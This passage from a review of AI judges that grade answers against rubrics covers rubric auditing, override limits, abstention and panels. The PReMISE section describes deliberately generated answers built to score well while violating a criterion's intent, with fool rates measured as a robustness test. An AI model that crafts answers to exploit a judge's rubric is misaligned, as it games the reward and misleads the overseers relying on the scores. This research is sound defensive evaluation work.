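| No list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Criteria written from the question alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| One answer at a time | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Guideline as it was before the search | 85.4 | 74.6 |

This is partial evidence about having a judge compare two answers using a specific rubric, a method that JudgmentBench and RubricRAG did not test. The method beat comparison without a rubric in the CDRRM tests, and it beat scoring one answer at a time here. Neither result comes from expert legal work, where comparison without a rubric did so well.

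Rubric-based judging has a mixed record against plain preference judging. With the small Qwen3-8B as judge, the Open Rubric System averaged 82.6 on four benchmarks, while a reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million preference pairs averaged 77.6. But the reward model scored about three points higher on both benchmarks in the table.

Jia and colleagues also trained a model with each kind of reward. The model trained with the Open Rubric System averaged 71.3 on five tests, compared with 68.4 for the one trained with a reward model, but almost three quarters of that difference came from a single test.

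Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics describes a related hybrid, JADE, which keeps a fixed set of evaluation skills but checks the specific claims in each answer against evidence. A judge using such a check might credit the squares proof without a second answer for comparison.

### Revising the rubric

Another option is to apply the rubric strictly and correct it between rounds of grading. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, revised its rubric to cover an unforeseen kind of good answer. Some agents blocked the problematic step of a task but completed the safe parts, and the judge at first failed to count this as abstaining. In a later check, the judge differed from the majority of three people on only 4 of 200 responses.

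Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, turn such repairs into a procedure for rubrics that apply to many questions. They audit the judge that a rubric produces, rather than the text alone, on four axes:

- Structural adequacy: does each criterion cover one behaviour, avoid contradicting itself, have clear limits and give the judge something concrete to look for in the answer?
- Reliability: do different judges agree, does one judge repeat its verdicts, and do the scores survive a paraphrase of the rubric?
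- Preference fit: do the criteria apply to the questions, and does a judge that uses them pick the answers people preferred?
- Adversarial robustness: can an answer score well while violating what a criterion is for?

The robustness test uses one model to write 500 answers designed to cheat a criterion. The judge scores them, and a third model, which does not see the scores, decides which of the high-scoring answers are really exploits. The fool rate is the share of the 500 answers that both score at least 7 out of 10 and are confirmed as exploits.

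The researchers audited rubrics from five other methods and several versions of their own:

| Rubric | Agreement among AI judges (alpha) | Picks the preferred answer | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
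| PReMISE, repaired for preferences | 0.50 | 68.6% | 43.2% |
| PReMISE, repaired for robustness | 0.52 | 64.9% | 36.0% |

AutoRule and Auto-Rubric matched people's preferences almost equally well, but attacks on AutoRule succeeded far more often. Judges also agreed with each other least when they used the rubric that was hardest to exploit. Both kinds of agreement were measured on ordinary answers, which rarely contain deliberate tricks, so neither is a good guide to how well a rubric resists attack.

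The two repairs fix different faults. The preference repair drops criteria on which the preferred answer doesn't win often enough. The robustness repair rewrites criteria, for example by capping the score or naming something the judge must not reward, and keeps an edit only if the fool rate falls and agreement among judges stays within a set limit.

The fool rates are rough because a majority of human annotators accepted only 72.7% of the exploits that the third model confirmed. Roy and colleagues also did not train a model on the repaired rubrics.

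In the maths example, an editor could change "uses the formula for an arithmetic series" to "justifies the total by a valid method". The robustness repair might reject this edit, because it accepts only changes that lower the fool rate. Like the repairs aimed at reward hacking, it mainly targets undeserved credit, whereas the squares proof was denied credit it deserved. After any such edit, the evaluator should also regrade the earlier answers. A locked rubric like that of Hong and colleagues would at least show that the wording had changed.

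### Overriding the rubric

A judge could adjust the rubric's result within limits and give a reason, as the more consistent semi-rigid judges did in Epstein's war games. Epstein has only proposed trying this in grading AI work. The size of the limit would matter. If the judge could add at most 3 points, the squares proof could rise from 3 to 6, still short of full marks. A limit of 7 would allow full marks, but would also let a careless judge turn almost any failure into a pass.

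*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) describes an override that can only raise a mark. An AI judge marks each solution twice, once against a fixed rubric of required steps and once against a flexible rubric that credits uncommon but valid methods, and the student receives the higher mark. The results suggest that this mark is more stable and closer to the marks human teaching assistants give. If the squares proof got 3 on the fixed rubric and 10 on the flexible one, it would receive 10. But a false proof that persuaded the judge under the flexible rubric would also receive a high mark, because the fixed rubric can't lower it, and this would be a serious weakness in a judge used for training.

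### Letting the judge say "cannot tell"

In Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software, a judge may mark a criterion as met, unmet or impossible to assess, and must explain every verdict in a sentence or two. The user decides in advance whether to leave out a criterion the judge could not assess, count it as zero, give it partial credit or treat it as failed.

That decision can change the score more than the abstention itself. Suppose the judge cannot assess whether the squares proof meets the formula criterion. Leaving that criterion out gives 3 of the remaining 5 points, or 0.60. Counting it as zero gives 0.30, and half credit gives 0.55.

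Autorubric's standard instructions tell the judge to abstain only rarely, for reasons such as a missing attachment or garbled text. The squares proof is legible and does not use the formula, so the judge should mark the criterion as unmet. The option to abstain covers missing evidence, but the problem here is an unsuitable rule.

AI judges seldom abstain even when they probably should. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine AI judges marked AI answers to 3,800 medical questions, and all of them could abstain. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the AI judges abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers overall. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge closest to the physicians, never abstained in 19,000 ratings, although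 it disagreed with the physicians' majority on about one in eight of the answers that all ten had marked. The two judges that abstained most were the least accurate, and they did not consistently abstain more often on harder questions.

Measuring a judge's uncertainty is a more promising method than asking the judge how certain it is. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calculated uncertainty from the probabilities that the model gave to "true" and "false" when deciding whether a factual answer was correct. It then used questions with known answers to set a cut-off that should keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. The limit applies to the highest plausible error rate, since the observed rate could be low by luck. If 10 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 16%, so that cut-off would satisfy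 a limit of 20% but not one of 15%.

When the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. The table shows the share of answers that a Qwen3-8B judge decided on an easier and a harder set of questions:

| Limit on the error rate | TriviaQA (easier) | HotpotQA (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 4% |
| 15% | 91% | 49% |
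| 20% | 100% | 74% |

Error rates stayed within the limit in every combination of judge and question set. Searching helped a great deal, since without it the same judge would have decided only 5% of the harder answers at the 20% limit. But a strict limit left nearly all the harder answers undecided. Badshah and colleagues call abstaining "human review", but they excluded the undecided answers without anyone reviewing them.

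### Asking other judges or a person

Adding judges has helped less than one might expect from RuVerBench, where the strongest judges rarely made the same mistakes. On Rao and Callison-Burch's synthetic chatbot conversations, a panel of three models chose the right label 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for its best member, Gemini 3 Flash. Another member, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 19.4% of the time. In the medical study, the best panel Philipp and colleagues found had a kappa of 0.695 with the physicians, compared with 0.694 for Gemini alone.

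A panel may be more useful for finding doubtful cases than for deciding them. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend that a person review cases on which the judges disagree. The pilot test for RubricEval supports this, since its judges were right much less often when they were split. Rao and Callison-Burch also warn that a judge's explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact, so reading it does not replace reviewing the work. Referring cases to people can create a lot of work. In the larger part of the medical study, two physicians failed to settle 2,770 of 18,000 answers, and a third had to mark them.

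Checks for disagreement or uncertainty could miss the squares proof, because every judge could be confident, and correct, that the answer does not use the series formula. The proof would still get 3 out of 10. A wide gap between a fixed and a flexible mark would be a better signal, but the study of handwritten maths used the gap only to raise marks, not to call in a person.

*SoK*, Nagl's (2026) review of legal grading, proposes combining several of these safeguards. The rubric would credit alternative lines of argument, software would check the evidence, the judge would grade each answer several times, and an examiner would read every script. The examiner should notice a sound argument that the rubric missed, but would save little time by using the AI judge. Nagl finds that the largest gap in the research concerns defensible alternative solutions, errors that follow from an earlier mistake,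 and the corrections examiners make to a model's marks.
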